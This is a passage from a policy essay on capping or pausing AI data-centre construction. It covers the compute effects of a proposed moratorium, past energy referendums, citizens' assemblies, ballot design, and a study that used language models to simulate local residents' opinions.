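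S. 4214 would work faster because it would stop half-finished projects. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of about 1.5 million H100s. Meta expects its Hyperion campus to reach 3.7 million by January 2028, so an immediate halt could keep the largest single site to less than half the capacity it would otherwise have by then. Companies could partly get around this by training one model across several sites. Researchers at Epoch AI have outlined a 10 GW training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, although they expect developers to build larger single sites first.

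The ban on upgrading would reduce growth in computing even sooner, within a few months of becoming law, because new hardware can be installed quickly. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI computing, took about three months to do so in early 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year, according to Epoch AI.

### When a limit ends

A temporary limit doesn't permanently set AI back if companies make up the lost capacity afterwards. Suppose power stays frozen for one year, so effective compute grows 4.2-fold instead of 8.4-fold. If companies build both the missing capacity and the next year's normal addition as soon as the freeze ends, effective compute grows 16.8-fold in the second year. After two years it is about 71 times its starting level, the same as without a freeze.

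People who worry about AI safety call this stored-up potential an overhang. An overhang might be worse than steady growth, because developers and regulators would have to deal with two years' worth of new hardware in a single year. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, some methods discovered during the freeze might also prove unexpectedly powerful when developers first tried them at full scale.

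Companies are unlikely to catch up completely within a year, however. Their spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and they would need to raise far more than usual while competing for the same builders, turbines and transformers. They could recover more if the law let them buy land, obtain permits and order equipment during the halt, because they could then start building much sooner once it ended.

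Chip supply could speed or slow a recovery after the limit ended. If factories kept running, companies could store chips and install them once the limit was lifted. They might do even better to save their money and buy chips later, since Epoch AI finds that each dollar buys 49% more chip performance every year. But S. 4214 would also cut off most foreign sales, and chipmakers that lost so many customers would probably reduce production, which could take years to rebuild.

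A budget can prevent a rush to build after a halt better than a moratorium can, because legislators could set the annual additions for several years afterward. Capacity would then rise by, say, 20% a year instead of by as much as companies could afford. The law would need to set these amounts before the halt begins, while its supporters still have the votes to pass it.

### The safety case against a moratorium

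Some people who fear superintelligence still think a data-centre moratorium is a mistake because they expect it to fail in practice. AI companies and their investors would lobby to repeal it, national-security officials would want to keep up with China, and businesses across much of the economy are counting on growth from AI. While the moratorium lasted, existing data centres would keep running, and companies would put their money into better research or prepare power supplies for later. A year's halt might therefore delay the leading models by only a few months.

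These critics also ask what anyone would do with the extra months. They argue that workers who lose jobs to AI would still need help, and that China would not have to stop. If someone is going to build powerful AI, they would rather it happened in a country with a free press, elected leaders and researchers working on safety. They would prefer a treaty against building superintelligence, with inspectors monitoring data centres.

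The critics most fear a political backlash. Much of the public opposition to data centres is about water and electricity, and the critics think some of those complaints are wrong. If voters and politicians came to see AI safety as part of a left-wing environmental campaign, opponents could use that association to dismiss later, better-designed rules. The critics would rather build a coalition across parties by explaining how AI could help someone make a biological weapon or weaken nuclear deterrence. They also see possible benefits. A failed bill might still make a pause easier to discuss, and a halt of six to 12 months might leave the most important decisions to a new president after the 2028 election.

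The growth calculation supports their estimate of the delay. With methods improving threefold a year, a one-year freeze on power delays progress by about four months, and freezing chips as well delays it by about six. Reallocation and later catch-up would shorten both delays.

But S. 4214 is stronger than the short construction halt the critics have in mind, because it has no end date and covers upgrades. It also ties the end of the halt to new laws on AI safety, jobs and data centres, so the extra time is meant for passing them.

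The treaty and the moratorium may also be compatible. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) call for an internationally coordinated halt to the most advanced AI work, even though Barnett's research found that compute caps alone do little to slow new methods. He recommends combining caps with other measures, such as legal restrictions.

So far, little evidence supports the critics' claim about a backlash. Texas's Republican governor ordered his own pause, voters in several conservative states approved local limits, and a Republican has since backed the SAFE AI Act. The threat of a moratorium may even make moderate rules more attractive. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the advocacy group Public First Action, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the White House was taking a risk by relying on such limited regulation, because "plan B is Bernie at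 the moment."

The critics' worry about the message is harder to dismiss. Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*, an essay on the Sanders bill, accepts that Sanders is genuinely concerned about AI safety. In a discussion on Asterisk's site, one reader complained that an article had ignored the strongest version of the proposal, which opens with warnings about job losses and human extinction. The writer replied that this was deliberate because Sanders's public statement led with electricity costs, the environment and jobs.

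## Whether voters are well placed to decide, and how to inform them

Supporters of public votes on AI infrastructure argue mainly that people who will live with the noise, water use and higher bills should be able to refuse it. Critics reply that a town's voters ignore everyone outside it, and some on the left think a halt would help the richest companies. Earlier votes on energy produced decisions that lasted for decades, but they often left open what would replace whatever voters had rejected.

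### The case for a vote

The writer and organiser Astra Taylor told The New Republic that Americans are frustrated partly because companies build data centres without residents' knowledge or consent. Mitchell and Farrell add that communities are bearing the costs of a technology that could eliminate jobs and give companies new ways to manipulate prices and wages, while a small group of billionaires benefits. On this view, paying a fair price for the land doesn't resolve the neighbours' objections, because they aren't the ones selling it.

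This argument supports local approval but not necessarily a ballot, because an elected council could exercise the power of refusal that Mitchell and Farrell want. The case for asking voters directly is strongest where councils have signed secrecy agreements with developers or come to depend on the tax revenue.

Many supporters also object to a few companies deciding how quickly AI will change everyone's work and public life. *How to Make AI Serve the Public*, an agenda from One Project, which promotes participatory democracy, argues that no small group should direct such a technology, however well-intentioned. Companies that fear losing to a competitor can't easily slow down alone, so One Project wants binding rules that apply to all of them.

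Data centres are physical things the public can control. A company can copy software to another country in minutes, but it can't move a building, a substation and 15,000 chips that quickly. Taylor and Levin (2026), in *The fight against AI datacenters isn’t just about tech*, call data centres "an industry choke point that people can reach out and touch." They quote Zephyr Teachout, an antitrust expert, who thinks companies like Google will not accept democratic rules until people show force by blocking construction. Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026) also treats a moratorium as leverage for democratic control of AI, not as the final goal.

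Voters' leverage depends on how much a refusal hurts the company. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, support residents who oppose data centres but think companies can tolerate losing many of their proposals. They argue that opponents mostly defeat speculative projects at an early stage, while well-funded projects get through. Officials in Saline Township, Michigan, which has about 3,000 people, rejected a data centre backed by OpenAI and Oracle. The developers sued, and the township accepted a settlement that let construction go ahead. Schneier and Sanders also propose taxing AI computation and building publicly controlled AI. A statewide budget would hurt companies more than scattered local refusals, although they could still build in another state.

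### Benefits and harms outside the town

*The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (Depp, 2026), a post on the law and economics blog Truth on the Market, argues for growth. Depp accepts that residents may fairly ask about noise, water, bills and secret deals. But he thinks opponents mistake the visible building for the demand behind it, which includes medical research, banking and logistics as well as chatbots. He says that demand remains after a town rejects a data center, and he calls a moratorium "political rationing masquerading as prudence."

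A local vote can block a project whose total benefits exceed its costs. Suppose a data centre would cost each of a town's 20,000 residents $500 a year in noise, traffic and lower property values, or $10 million in total. It would also benefit 10 million people elsewhere by $3 each, or $30 million. The residents would vote no, and the net benefit of $20 million would be lost.

The same problem can lead a town to approve a harmful project. If the town receives $10 million a year in property tax while 5 million electricity customers across the region each pay $4 more, the project costs the region $10 million more than it brings in.

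Supporters can answer that the people affected should be the ones who vote. A state or region could vote on the total budget, and the host town could keep a veto over the site. In the first example, the people who benefit could pay the town $12 million a year and still be better off. But a payment like this can't settle a dispute about whether AI is dangerous, because residents of other towns and countries would share that risk.

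Depp also argues that officials don't know enough to ration capacity well. Following the economist Friedrich Hayek, he points out that the best site depends on thousands of local facts about power lines, cooling, land and customers, many of which companies learn only by trying. In his view, prices combine this knowledge, and a freeze stops companies from learning more. He would instead require developers to put down deposits, meet construction deadlines and pay for the equipment they need. Utilities had created at least 38 special tariffs for large customers by early 2026, 30 of them since the start of 2025.

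This is a good argument against letting officials pick every site and technology. It is much weaker against a cap divided into shares that companies buy at auction, since companies would still use what they know to decide where and how to build. The prices Depp discusses also cover electricity, water and grid equipment. None of them would rise because a new model had become more dangerous, so people who want to slow AI need another way to limit it.

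### Scarcity and unequal access

Holly Buck, an academic, wants democratic control of AI but opposes a moratorium. In Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution*, she argues that a halt meant to stop the concentration of wealth would probably make it worse, and asks the left to consider the consequences for global justice. Taylor and Levin report that two executives at Palantir, a surveillance technology company, argued similarly in The Washington Post that blocking infrastructure would make AI a tool of the wealthy.

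The economic reasoning is sound but incomplete. If nobody can build new data centres, the owners of existing ones can charge more. In the example state's auction, new capacity cost $40,000 per megawatt a year. A company that already had 2,000 MW and paid nothing for the right to use it would have an advantage of up to $80 million a year over a company that had to buy the same amount at auction.

Taylor and Levin reply that the richest companies already control AI and have direct access to politicians, so organised refusal is one of the few forms of power other people have. Mitchell and Farrell's figures support the claim about control. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control about two-thirds of the world's cloud infrastructure, so rapid construction hasn't spread ownership widely. But that doesn't show that a cap would spread it more widely. To avoid rewarding incumbents, a state could charge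 the same annual fee for existing capacity as for new capacity, and reserve some capacity for public bodies and small companies. Mitchell and Farrell would go further and separate the ownership of cloud infrastructure, AI models and the applications built on them.

A poor former mill town may want a data centre's tax revenue, as Jay in Maine did, and resent a statewide rule supported mainly by richer towns. Another poor town may end up with a project that a better-organised town refused.

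*Legal Infrastructure for Inclusive Tech Development*, by Effoduh, Eze and Ufot, proposes four tests of fairness to poorer countries: who receives the benefits, who bears the burdens, who has a voice in setting standards, and whether countries can build their own capacity. By these tests, one American state's budget would do little harm abroad. The export controls in S. 4214 would be much less fair, because they would deny chips to countries that had no say in the conditions. A fairer version could allow those countries a limited amount of computing for health, education and research.

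Some cities in poorer countries also want conditions on data centres. Mumbai, Nairobi, Johannesburg and Medellín are among more than 40 cities that signed a pact on standards for sustainable data centres, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, which tracks companies' effects on human rights. The cities asked for community benefits but did not reject data centres altogether.

Critics also object that a single yes-or-no question doesn't let voters distinguish between uses. Someone who would welcome a hospital's cancer research but not another chatbot can't vote for one and against the other. A measure can partly address this by exempting particular uses or reserving capacity for them, but voters must still accept or reject the whole package.

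### Three earlier votes on energy

#### Austria, 1978

On 5 November 1978 Austrians voted on a law allowing nuclear power, and in particular the start-up of a finished 692 MW reactor at Zwentendorf. They rejected it by 1,606,777 votes to 1,576,709, or 50.47% to 49.53%, on a turnout of 64%.

Some people may have been voting on the government rather than the nuclear plant. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky, who supported the plant, hinted that he might resign if he lost, and the main opposition party turned against the project, according to *Protests and Referendum Against the Zwentendorf Nuclear Power Plant*, a page by Austria's national history museum (hdgö). PLAGE, an Austrian anti-nuclear group, reports a 1980 survey of 1,500 people in which 52.5% still opposed the plant. This suggests that Kreisky's hint doesn't fully explain the result, but the evidence is limited because a sample that size has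 a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points and the Three Mile Island reactor accident in the United States happened between the vote and the survey.

Parliament banned nuclear power six weeks after the vote. In 1979 it unanimously resolved that any change should need a two-thirds majority and another referendum. Politicians kept looking for a way to open the plant. *Bundesverfassungsgesetz betreffend die Durchführung einer Volksabstimmung über die friedliche Nutzung der Kernenergie* (Heindl, Köck and Resch, 1985) proposed a second vote with a different design.

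They pointed out that in an ordinary Austrian referendum, voters decide only whether a particular law takes effect. If parliament passed a law lifting the ban and voters rejected it, the ban would remain, but nobody would have decided what to do with the reactor. Under their proposal, a yes would end the ban, while a no would put it in the constitution and require the owner to dispose of the plant in the most economical way. The second vote never took place, and the Chernobyl disaster in 1986 ended hopes of opening the plant. Austria added a nuclear ban to its constitution in 1999.

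The decision was expensive because it came after construction. By 1985 the plant had cost 14 billion schillings, or about €1 billion. Its owner sought about 7.2 billion schillings in compensation for the ban, but the Constitutional Court found no breach of the owner's property rights, according to JUSLINE, a legal database. Austria also built a coal and gas plant nearby, which voters hadn't chosen. It opened in 1987 and used the reactor's power lines.

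#### Sacramento, 1989

The Sacramento Municipal Utility District, a publicly owned utility in California, ran the 918 MW Rancho Seco reactor, which had produced less than 40% of its potential output over its life. In 1988 voters narrowly declined to close the reactor immediately and gave the utility a trial period. They voted again on 6 June 1989, and 53.4% opposed letting the utility keep operating it.

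The utility began shutting the plant down the next day and never restarted it. It bought power from other suppliers, paid customers to use less electricity and became an early investor in solar power. It later opened a gas plant of about 500 MW beside the old reactor. In 2020, gas supplied an estimated 35% of its power, roughly the same share as the renewable sources it counted as green.

Voters here were better placed than most to judge the costs. Many had paid for the reactor's breakdowns through their bills and would also pay for replacement power. They had also seen the results of the trial period. People elsewhere had no vote, though they shared the effects of burning more gas. A state could copy the trial period by releasing part of its data-centre budget for two years, publishing audits and then asking voters whether to release the rest.

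#### Zurich, 2008

Zurich voters approved a change to the city's basic law on 30 November 2008, with 76.4% in favour. It set a goal of cutting energy use to 2,000 watts per person, and carbon dioxide emissions to one tonne per person a year by 2050. The city also agreed not to acquire new stakes in nuclear plants. The 2,000 watts are an average rate, equal to 17,520 kWh a year, and cover heat and transport as well as electricity. Residents were using more than twice that much.

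Energy use per person fell in the following years but stayed well above the goal. The city improved its buildings, expanded heating networks and bought more renewable power. In 2022 about three-quarters of voters approved a stricter climate target of net zero for the city's direct emissions by 2040.

Zurich's vote resembles an infrastructure budget because voters chose a quantity and left officials to work out how to reach it. But it set no limit for any household or company, and the deadline was more than 40 years away, so people could support it without giving up much at the time. The goal also left out energy used elsewhere to make the goods that residents bought. A city data-centre budget would have the same gap if residents and companies used AI running in another city.

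### A citizens' assembly before the vote

A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people chosen by lot, somewhat like a jury. They hear experts with opposing views, discuss the evidence and make recommendations. One Project prefers assemblies to putting AI policy directly to a popular vote, and would use referendums to ratify the assemblies' recommendations.

The example state could choose an assembly of 100 people who match its population in age, income, education and region. Over several weekends, the members could question utilities, AI companies, people who live near data centres, and researchers who disagree about the risks of AI. They would then write a few possible budgets, each with rules on who gets a share, and the public would choose among them. If legislators could rewrite the options afterwards, the assembly would have little influence, so the law should limit such changes.

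The best-known example is Ireland, where in 2017 an assembly of 99 citizens and a chair recommended replacing the constitutional ban on most abortions. In a referendum the following year, 66.4% of voters agreed. But an assembly does not guarantee a popular proposal. In 2024 Irish voters rejected two amendments on the family and care, with 67.7% and 73.9% voting against. Both amendments followed recommendations from an assembly on gender equality, but the government had changed the wording.

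Between 1996 and 1998, eight Texas utilities ran deliberative polls, in which a random sample of customers answered questions, spent a weekend learning about energy, and answered again. On average, the share willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from about half to more than four-fifths. Texas utilities and regulators used the results when planning new wind power. One Project cites a review of 100 studies of deliberation that found gains in participants' political knowledge and reasoning.

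These effects are on participants, and most voters will never spend a weekend studying the subject. Oregon has tried to inform other voters through its Citizens' Initiative Review, in which a small panel studies a ballot measure and writes a page for the official voters' pamphlet. In survey experiments, people who read the page knew more about the measure than those who didn't. Assemblies also have a selection problem, since most people decline the invitation. It helps to pay members and cover their childcare costs, but organisers still have to check that those who accept don't all start with the same view of AI.

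### More than two answers on the ballot

A ballot with several budget levels gives voters more choice but can easily produce an unclear result. In 1980 Swedish voters chose among three plans for nuclear power, all of which would eventually have ended it. The plans received 18.9%, 39.1% and 38.7% of the vote, and the remaining ballots were blank. Parliament decided to close every reactor by 2010 but later dropped the deadline, and several reactors are still running.

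Suppose the example state offers three annual budgets for new capacity:

| Budget | Voters' first choice |
|---|---|
| 0 MW | 40% |
| 500 MW | 25% |
| 1,500 MW | 35% |

If the option with the most votes wins, the state adopts a freeze with 40% of the vote, although the other 60% wanted to allow some building. A second round without the least popular option would exclude 500 MW, the best compromise. In a head-to-head vote, 500 MW would beat a freeze by 60% to 40% if everyone who wants 1,500 MW prefers 500 MW to zero. It would beat 1,500 MW by 65% to 35% if everyone who wants a freeze prefers 500 MW to 1,500 MW.

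The state could avoid this by using the median, which is the middle vote when all votes are ordered from the smallest budget to the largest. The lowest 40% of votes are for zero and the next 25% are for 500 MW, so the median is 500 MW. Exaggerating doesn't help voters. Someone who wants 400 MW can't lower the result by voting for zero, because a vote for 400 MW is already below the median.

The median works well for a single number that people can place on a scale from too little to too much. It can't also set how much goes to hospitals or how much computing each site may do. An assembly could settle those rules first, or the ballot could include a second question on the share reserved for hospitals. More than two or three questions would probably confuse people, especially at the end of a long ballot.

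### Cost statements and campaign money

Voters need estimates of data centres' effects from someone who doesn't stand to gain from the results. Brookings, a policy research institute, notes that these estimates vary greatly because analysts lack access to companies' records on construction and operations. To produce better ones, a state auditor or utility commission would need the power to demand those records before the vote.

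Depp's evidence shows why voters need more than a single headline figure. He cites an analysis by the consultancy Energy and Environmental Economics (E3) of PJM's capacity price, which is what suppliers receive for promising to have power ready at peak times. Growth in peak demand, mostly from data centres, caused roughly half of the price increase between 2024–25 and 2025–26. Plant retirements, market rules and other problems caused the rest. People who want to restrict data centres and people who want to build more could each quote only the half that helps their case.

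E3 also found no quantitative evidence that other customers had systematically subsidised data centres in the past, but the Data Center Coalition paid for that report, and E3 warned that the research was too limited to predict the future. In Georgia, regulators approved a plan expected to save a typical household about $50 a year, much of it because of revenue from large new customers, though this forecast covers only one utility. A useful statement for voters would give a range of bill changes for each budget level and list what would make bills rise or fall.

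Water figures need the same care. US data centres directly used about 17 billion gallons in 2023, a small share of the national total, but that share doesn't show the effect on a town whose wells run low every August. Depp would measure use by watershed and at peak periods. The statement could also include estimates of the effect on tax revenue and of how much refused capacity would probably move elsewhere, with a note wherever the evidence is too weak for a number.

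Campaign spending is harder to control. In Britain, the official campaign on each side of the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union could spend up to £7 million. An American state couldn't impose a similar limit. The US Supreme Court struck down a ban on companies' spending in referendum campaigns in 1978, and limits on contributions to ballot-measure committees in 1981.

States can still require campaigns to disclose quickly who is paying for them, including the companies behind any group with a local-sounding name. They can also send every household an equal statement from each side, or give both campaigns public money. Schneier and Sanders favour public financing as a way to reduce corporate influence within these legal limits. A developer could still outspend residents, but public money would at least let residents afford to explain their case.

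### Polling AI agents in place of residents

Surveys and assemblies cost money, and residents often give their views only after a project is well advanced. In *What AI Speaks for Your Community* (2025), Wu, Han and Ren of the University of California, Riverside, propose asking simulated residents much earlier. A run cost $36.20 and usually took more than a day.

Researchers simulated residents of Taylor County in Texas and Loudoun County in Virginia. For each county, they applied a statistical method to census figures to create 1,000 imaginary residents with realistic combinations of age, income, education and other traits. A language model then answered 13 questions as each resident, after receiving information about the county and a hypothetical 100 MW data centre.

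With OpenAI's GPT-5, 43.6% of the simulated residents in Taylor County supported the project and about 2% opposed it. In Loudoun County, 9.7% supported it and about 15% opposed it. Most of the others were neutral. Water and utility bills were leading concerns in both counties, which matched Heatmap's national survey of real people.

Some answers varied greatly with the choice of model. When Wu and colleagues used Alibaba's Qwen for Taylor County, 91% of the simulated residents expected the data centre to have positive economic effects, compared with 20% under GPT-5. About 40% distrusted the government's ability to regulate the data centre under GPT-5, but almost none did under Qwen. The simulated residents and the data centre were the same, so these differences came from the models.

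The figure of only 2% opposed is another reason for caution. In the Heatmap survey, 42% of real voters opposed a nearby data centre. That survey was national and had no neutral option, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but 2% is still hard to believe. Local voters later rejected data centres by large margins in most of the places that held votes in 2026.

The proposal includes a way to correct such errors, though Wu and colleagues didn't have the money to use it. They would survey real people in several counties and record how far the simulated results missed. Suppose the error was no more than 30 percentage points in 90% of those counties. If a simulation then showed 44% support in a new, similar county, actual support would be between 14% and 74%, with about 90% confidence. That range is too wide to show whether most residents wanted the project.

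Even an accurate simulation of residents' opinions wouldn't amount to their consent. Simulated residents can't bargain for a quieter cooling system, and nobody is accountable to them if the wells run dry. The companies that supply the models may also want more data centres. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that simulated opinions may not substitute for those of real people, and offer the method as an early screening tool for developers. But a developer could use the same tool to find the county least likely to resist. Taylor and Levin describe a report that a speaker at a 2025 industry conference talked about going undercover in bars and churches to gauge local resistance.

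A public body could use the method more safely to test a draft questionnaire or look for concerns its experts had missed. It would then need to ask real residents the revised questions and publish their answers beside the simulated ones, so that people could see how much they differed.
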